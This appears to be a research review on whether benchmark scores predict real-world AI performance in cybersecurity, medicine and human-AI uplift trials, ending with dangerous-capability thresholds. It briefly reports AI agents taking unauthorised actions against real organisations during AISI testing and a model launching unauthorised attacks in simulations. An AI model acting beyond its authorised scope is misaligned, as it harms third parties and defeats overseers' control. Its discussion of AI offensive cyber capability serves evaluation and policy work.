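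The ranges provide a direct check on whether CTF-style scores predict success in a longer attack. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks at every difficulty level. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Opus 4.6 reached step 16. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

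A two-point difference in success rate, which few people would notice on a set of puzzles, becomes much larger over a long chain of steps. A model that gets through each step 96% of the time will complete all 32 steps in 27% of attempts, while one that manages 98% will do so in 52%. This calculation treats every step as equally hard, which isn't true of a real attack. AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. It also treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

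A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes computers that run industrial machinery. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that simulated ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges are still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The designers made sure there was a way through, there are no defenders or security tools, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

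Stealth may be the largest gap. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) put defences into its simulated networks and found that models could get past some of them but left warning signs. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models have improved a great deal since then, but perhaps not at stealth. Astra scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks.

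### Flaws that nobody had planted

The best evidence that models' skills extend beyond contests is that they find new flaws in products people use. While attempting Irregular's real targets, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. The database flaw would let an attacker run commands on the server. The browser flaw was less serious than it sounds, because an attacker would normally also have to break through a protective layer that Irregular had switched off. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nonetheless gives Astra the top rating for hacking ability on its own risk scale (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

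Real work also requires restraint, which a more capable model doesn't necessarily have. A professional tester agrees with the client which systems to attack, and attacking anything else may be a crime. Contest rules require players to stay within bounds, but players earn no points for doing so. AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

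### Defending a network

A CTF score is better evidence of skill at attacking than of skill at a security team's work. An attacker can fail repeatedly and still win, and can usually tell when an attack has worked. At Kimi K3's rate of one takeover in ten, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success, provided nobody noticed the failures. Defenders have to stop every attempt, and they get no signal like a CTF flag to confirm that they have fixed the last flaw.

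Claude did moderately well in two defensive contests in 2025, placing 10th of 28 teams in a qualifying round of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition and 6th of 9 in the regional final. Its job was easier than the students' because the attackers targeted it less aggressively in the first event and it had no security cameras to protect in the second. Anthropic describes one server that displayed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to every visitor. Each time Claude tried to log in, the animation filled its working memory and displaced the login task.

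*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defence in 23 matches, each between two AI teams using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to protect one machine and break into its opponent's identical one. Defence succeeded more often than attack only when fixing a flaw was enough to count as success. Of the 46 teams, 25 fixed at least one flaw in their own machine and 13 broke into their opponent's. Only 11 fixed a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 7 of those had no intruder get in. Some of those 7 may have had a weak opponent rather than a good defence.

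Balassone and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that AI favours attackers. The comparison is uneven, though, because the defending agents had full control of their machine while the attackers started with only an address. Forty-six teams are also too few to show that the two rates are equal. The more useful result is that the defenders' success rate fell by more than half when their fixes also had to keep the services running, which any real employer would insist on.

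Security teams spend much of their day sorting alarms, which CTFs and AISI's ranges don't test. A CTF player can make dozens of wrong guesses on the way to a flag without penalty, but wrong guesses matter when sorting alarms. Suppose a company's systems raise 10,000 alarms a day and ten of them are real attacks. A model that recognises 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alarms will pass on about 110 alarms, of which 10 are real. Staff would have far fewer alarms to check, but ten out of every eleven would still be false. If the model wrongly flagged 5%, there would be about 50 false warnings for each real one.

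The UK government had a similar problem when it used models to look for flaws in its own public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that a month-long pilot across nine organisations produced 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model costs. That is about £32 each, excluding the cost of staff to check them. Some of the flaws were already known and covered by other safeguards. The agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them, and each confirmed flaw then had to wait for someone to write, review and install a fix. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

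AISI staff had similar success when they spent two weeks using models to search a test copy of their own research platform for security problems. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

The government teams also found that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it. With a well-designed process, many of the leading models and those just behind them were about equally good at scanning code. The Centre gives no scores for this, and a harder task might have separated the models. But if the finding is right, a security team may gain less from choosing the model with the best CTF record than from spending the same effort on checking and repairing what its current model finds.

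## Medical exam scores and clinical tasks done by models

In early 2023, ChatGPT scored around the pass mark on practice questions for the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, released that March, scored 87.6% on questions in the same style, according to *Medical reasoning in LLMs*. By 2025, OpenAI's small model o3-mini could correctly answer 65 of 68 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from licensing-exam questions.

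A model takes the exam without the supervised clinical training that doctors get, and it may also reach the right answers in ways that work only on exams.

### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose an exam question describes a 58-year-old gardener with a mole on his shoulder that has been growing for six months. The question includes a photograph of the mole, which is a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), and the options are melanoma, a harmless waxy growth, a wart, a scar and ringworm. A model could answer correctly by using the ragged border and uneven colour in the photograph, or by picking melanoma without using the photograph, because growing moles in exam questions usually turn out to be melanomas. In a clinic, where most changing moles are harmless, a model that used the second method would frighten many healthy people with a false diagnosis.

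In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on such shortcuts by altering questions that pair a short case with a medical image. The questions came from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. GPT-5's results were typical of the stronger models.

| Change to the questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (JAMA) | 87% | 83% |
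| Remove the image (NEJM) | 81% | 68% |
| Remove the image (175 NEJM questions that need it) | 66% | 38% |
| Shuffle the options, with no image (same 175) | 38% | 32% |
| Replace all four wrong options with unrelated ones, with no image (same 175) | 38% | 20% |
| Swap the image so that a different option is right (40 NEJM questions) | 83% | 52% |

GPT-5 got 38% of the 175 questions right without the image, although clinicians had agreed that the image was necessary and guessing would give 20%. The wrong options seem to have helped, because question writers choose ones that a doctor might confuse with the right answer, so the diagnosis can be partly inferred from the list. The model may also have seen the questions in training. With four unrelated wrong options, GPT-5 did no better than chance. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer. The exam counts refusals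 as failures, even though a doctor who hasn't received the scan should also refuse.

GPT-5 did use the image when it had one. With the image present, shuffling the options did not lower its score, and replacing the wrong options with unrelated ones raised it from 66% to 91%. The results with swapped images are more worrying. In the mole question, the equivalent error would be still answering "melanoma" after the image was replaced with one of a harmless growth. But its 52% score with swapped images is well above chance, so GPT-5 often did change its answer, and Gu and colleagues accept that the new images may have been harder to read.

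Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3's from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

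Some of the drop may have little to do with medicine. To choose "None of the other answers", a test-taker has to rule out every alternative, whereas the original question only requires picking the most plausible answer. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to any doctors, so we can't tell how many points they would lose. The sample is also small. The published margins of error are all multiples of 1/74, so they probably come from an earlier version with 74 questions.

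Neither study tested a model from 2026, so they don't show whether current models still fail. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, is well behind today's best. The drops are probably smaller now. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two models that lost the least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones trained to reason at length, as most leading models now are. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better on the altered questions. Running Bedi and colleagues' 68 questions on a current model would be an inexpensive way to check.

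### Checking the exam against hospital records

Whether these shortcuts matter depends on how models do with real patients. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should check medical benchmarks against hospital data before using them to judge models. Examiners refined the licensing exam over decades based on how people performed, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for models. Yet 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public exam-based benchmarks.

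The researchers tried such a check on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten patients whose doctors had written that answer in the "Assessment and Plan" part of their notes. The models then had to make the same decisions from the notes, without a list of options.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam answer right | Real cases, exam answer wrong |
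|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

The models' average score fell from 61% on the exam to 36% on the patients. Exam scores also didn't help predict how the models ranked on the patients. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but across these seven models it works out at about −0.06. Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the real notes, raises it to about 0.18. With so few models, and exam scores between 49% and 75%, neither correlation is reliable.

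Alaa and colleagues also tested whether a model that answers an exam question correctly does better with the ten matching patients. They compared each model's accuracy on those patients with its accuracy on all the real cases and found little improvement. That comparison understates the link, because the full set includes the patients being compared with it. A fairer comparison is with the cases where the model got the matching exam question wrong. The last column gives accuracy on those cases, derived from the other three columns on the assumption that they all cover the same questions. PMY MedLlama got 45% of real cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly, and about 9% when it hadn't. For four of the seven models, the first figure is at least two and a half times the second. A model's answer to an exam question was therefore quite a good clue to whether it knew that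 topic, even though total scores were little help in choosing between models.

The low scores on real cases also call for caution. GPT-4's 71% on MedQA is far below the 87.6% reported elsewhere, so the prompts or the choice of questions may have lowered its score. A plan can also mention a drug the patient has taken for years, so the patient may have little in common with the one in the exam question. Alaa and colleagues suggest that researchers and clinicians work out a better way to match patients to questions.

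They also compared the content of the exam and the notes. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and its cases contain only the information the candidate needs. Real notes mention many more medical concepts, which are often irrelevant to the decision.

Hospitals are reluctant to share records, so Alaa and colleagues propose that each hospital test benchmarks on its own patients and publish only the results. Some researchers would rather skip benchmarks and measure whether a model improves doctors' decisions, as randomised trials can. Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers cannot deploy a model in a working hospital, and that a simulated consultation is also a test that needs validating.

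A stronger reply is that their evidence comes from old models. Newer models have often beaten doctors on tests that look much more like a doctor's work.

### Answering patients and clinicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic conversations built with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model being tested replies to the last message in each conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, then grades the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation, such as facts to include or jargon to avoid. GPT-4.1's grades match doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades match each other.

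HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o, 41.8 for o1 and 59.8 for o3. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only 56.9 for Astra, a much stronger model released more than a year after o3. The benchmark seems to have stopped measuring the difference. OpenAI believes HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", where further differences between leading models mean little.

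Reply length also affects the score, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now adjusts for this, and Astra's adjusted score is 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test of questions from clinicians, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 3,818 characters, so its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8. After the adjustment, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5.

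The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional when it came out. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone, 4.4 points above the doctors, and the software in ChatGPT for Clinicians added another 10.9 points, bringing the score to 59.0. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* adds that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses, and that the test deliberately includes extra hard conversations. Both choices probably made the test harder for models than ordinary questions. But other factors may have favored the models, since OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it, and doctors don't usually answer colleagues in polished essays.

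OpenAI prefers HealthBench Professional partly because gains on it have predicted gains on other tests the company runs internally. This is evidence of predictive validity, but the comparison is with other test scores, not patient outcomes.

HealthBench also grades only one reply per conversation. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducts the whole consultation. In a study by Google researchers, AMIE and primary care doctors used text chat to interview actors playing patients, and specialists rated AMIE higher on most measures, including diagnosis and empathy. Doctors normally see and hear their patients, so text chat probably put them at a disadvantage. In a separate test on difficult published cases, AMIE received the details of each case in a single summary and could list ten possible diagnoses, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sequential Diagnosis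 with Language Models*.

### Deciding which tests to order

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well models choose what information to gather. They turned 304 difficult NEJM cases into exchanges that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or doctor can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the information requested. If the real patient never had a test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Each visit costs $300, and tests are priced from the list of a large US health system.

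| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 | about $5,600 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80% | $2,396 | about $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 86% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that has a model, here o3, play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

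Memorization is unlikely to explain these results. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Its developers did not look at those cases until the design was final.

The comparison with doctors is much less convincing. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. They couldn't search the web or ask a colleague, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. NEJM also picks its cases for being difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial illness, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and scored 20%, but they plainly don't misdiagnose four out of five of their own patients, so a model's 80% can't be read as its success rate in everyday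 practice either.

Models have also done worse in some realistic settings. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites a large study in which models made poor recommendations for real emergency-room patients, despite high exam scores. That study, too, involved older models.

### Newer tests of clinical work

In 2026 the best models still have plenty of room to improve on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows with 54. The index is meant to reflect jobs such as reconstructing a patient's treatment from several hundred pages of records, and reasoning over long documents counts for 15% of the score. But half of the score comes from general tests of office work, tool use and reasoning. Artificial Analysis chose the tests by matching them to a list of tasks in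 health occupations, so the case for the index rests on what its tests cover. It includes no patient outcomes.

Stanford HAI's *MedArena* uses questions from practising clinicians, who see answers from two randomly chosen models and pick the one they prefer. The questions are real, but a clinician who doesn't know the answer may pick the more persuasive answer over the correct one.

A hospital could test either ranking the way Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA. It would give current models its own patients' notes, compare their decisions with what the doctors did and with the patients' outcomes, and check whether the models came out in the same order as in the ranking.

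## Randomised trials of people working with models

Many people use an AI model as an assistant, and how much it helps them is a separate question from how well it does alone. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning the improvement in what a person can do with the model compared with what they can do without it. A model that gets 95% of diagnoses right gives no uplift to someone who forgets to mention the main symptom, and very little to a specialist who would have got 94% right anyway.

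Researchers measure uplift with randomised trials because a person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without the model. They assign access to the model at random, then compare the groups, known as arms. With enough people, the arms should be alike in everything except access to the model. Some trials also run the model alone on the same tasks, which shows how much of its ability is lost when a person uses it.

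### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each of 1,298 UK adults named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants in three arms used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, with one model per arm. Those in the control arm used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

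When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models were less accurate at choosing what to do, picking the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants picked it about 43% of the time, with no clear difference between those who had a model and those who didn't.

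The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points because the model didn't get the facts or misunderstood them. It fell by at least another 34 points after the model had given a right answer. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random.

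The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never added any more symptoms. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients, played by another model, were no better a guide. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

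The participants were paid £2.25 to act out somebody else's illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The models are also old. A newer one that questioned users as a doctor does might recover much of the missing information, but users would still have to recognise the right answer.

### Doctors with a model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, even though doctors know which symptoms matter. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and one also had GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, and for sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it,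 and the margin of error on the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because the researchers had refined their prompt beforehand, while nine of the 25 doctors given the model had used such a model at most once before. Two later trials gave doctors more help in using the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate on a diagnosis and tested two ways of working with it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. They counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

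| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues (custom GPT-4) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The last column divides the doctors' gain by what they would have gained by copying the model. The trials scored different things, so only this column allows even a rough comparison between them. Two trials used versions of GPT-4, and doctors closed far more of the gap between their scores and the model's with the version designed for collaboration. This suggests that how doctors work with a model can matter a great deal.

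In the kidney trial, doctors gave their own answer, then saw GPT-5's and could change theirs. The doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they had first got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The doctors in this trial therefore made many more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

Before seeing any suggestions, the doctors with GPT-5 scored 25%, compared with 37% in the other arm. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Comparing their answers before and after would therefore exaggerate the uplift, giving 32 points instead of the 20-point difference between the arms. The 20 points may also be too high, because the doctors without GPT-5 had no other reference sources.

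Training may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial of doctors in a lower-middle-income country who first took a course on using AI. They scored 71% with a model, while doctors without one scored 43%.

### Patients in Nairobi

These trials all used written cases, but Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model on real patients. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of its care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes automatically during the visit, so the officer doesn't have to think of a question or write a prompt. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer must read a red warning before continuing.

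*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison covering 39,849 visits. Independent doctors read the notes and found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers, who worked for Penda and OpenAI, found no significant difference between the two groups in how many patients said they felt better.

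The randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, it randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI.

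After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because patients in the two arms were distributed differently across the clinics. For example, one clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI arm but 9% of those in the other arm.

The trial therefore doesn't show whether the tool helps patients. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, though 13 fewer would be a large improvement on a failure rate of about 20 per 1,000. Most patients recovered regardless of who treated them, just as most of the American hospital patients survived regardless of their doctor's exam score. Hospital stays and deaths were even rarer than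 failures, so detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients.

The tool improved the clinical officers' work on paper. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. But much of the advice had no effect. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, yet the clinical officers followed only 20% of them fully and another 57% in part.

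### Experienced programmers

The best-known trial in software is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 developers doing 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

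Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown is weak evidence about other settings, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the tools date from the first half of 2025.

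METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original developers (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved.

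The trial ran into problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

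A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks take ten hours without AI, but with it half take nine hours and half take two. AI cuts the total time by 45%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves one hour, the trial will measure a cut of 10%. This selection effect gets worse as the tools improve, because developers have more to lose by working without them.

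METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### Attackers with chatbots, then an agent

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a non-profit research institute, to find out whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people attempt three simulated attacks, each a chain of security challenges. Half the participants could use chatbots, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

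The researchers found that AI generally did not significantly help people complete the attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most with the opening questions, perhaps by giving them enough confidence to carry on. The model refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

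RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and read the results itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

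RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the re-test four weeks later. Someone who read only the trial would have learned that AI gave little help with the attacks, although a publicly available agent could already carry them out.

The re-test had no participants or control arm, so it measured what the agent could do rather than what a random novice would achieve with it. The difference is probably small if the novice only has to install a program and type a simple request. It is hard to tell why the results improved so much, because RAND changed both the models and the way of using them. A chatbot user has to copy each command, interpret the error message and decide what to try next, whereas an agent does all of this itself.

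Like most of the cyber ranges AISI uses, the challenges also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need people who can detect and respond to attacks. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This was good reason to expect that models would help people with biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with this kind of knowledge could help beginners with practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and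 half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

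Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models were more likely to succeed at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

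Models helped much more when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

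Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if beginners mostly needed to see how to do something. But lack of physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because the models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. They were less useful on a task that required detailed analysis, where they often gave wrong answers. These errors were a fault of the mid-2025 models, and newer ones may not share it.

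### Why a high score may not become uplift

These trials suggest three reasons why a model that scores well may not help people perform better, and improvements in models won't remove all three equally quickly.

Some of the loss happens in communication between the person and the model. This is easiest to see when the model does well alone and gives the person the right answer, but the person doesn't use it, as happened in Oxford's trial, the kidney trial and Nairobi. A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4, but doctors still ignored about half of the GPT-5 suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes. Better design seems to help. An agent that does the whole job avoids most of the problem, but it can't notice a patient's symptoms for them or make a doctor accept its diagnosis.

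People can also fail because they lack physical skill, even when they understand a model's instructions perfectly. Higher scores on written questions won't help much with that, and a contest with no hands-on work doesn't measure it. Among these trials, only the laboratory one tested physical skill.

The third reason is that even well-run trials go out of date. A trial's margin of error accounts for the chance that different people might have taken part, but not for the release of a better model. RAND's trial was sound evidence that 2025 chatbots gave its participants little help, but it was almost no evidence of what an agent would do a few months later. The Oxford data were already a year old when the journal accepted the paper. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

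For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. They describe solutions such as standard task libraries and systems that track which version of everything was used. RAND's re-test shows why keeping the tasks is useful. The trial took about five months and 157 people, while checking the new agent cost less than $20.

A check like that works when the agent can do the whole task. If the agent now succeeds alone, an earlier finding of no uplift is probably out of date. The check wouldn't have helped in the Oxford trial, where the models could already name the conditions but people did no better with the models than without them. Finding out whether a newer chatbot helps patients more requires repeating the trial with people.

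## What contest results can and cannot do for dangerous-capability thresholds

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model before releasing it, and usually can't wait months for the results of a trial. Many developers have therefore published *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards must apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 developers' policies, most of which compare such thresholds with test results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies have also served as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the EU.

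### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. It addresses risks of "severe harm", which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only the goal.

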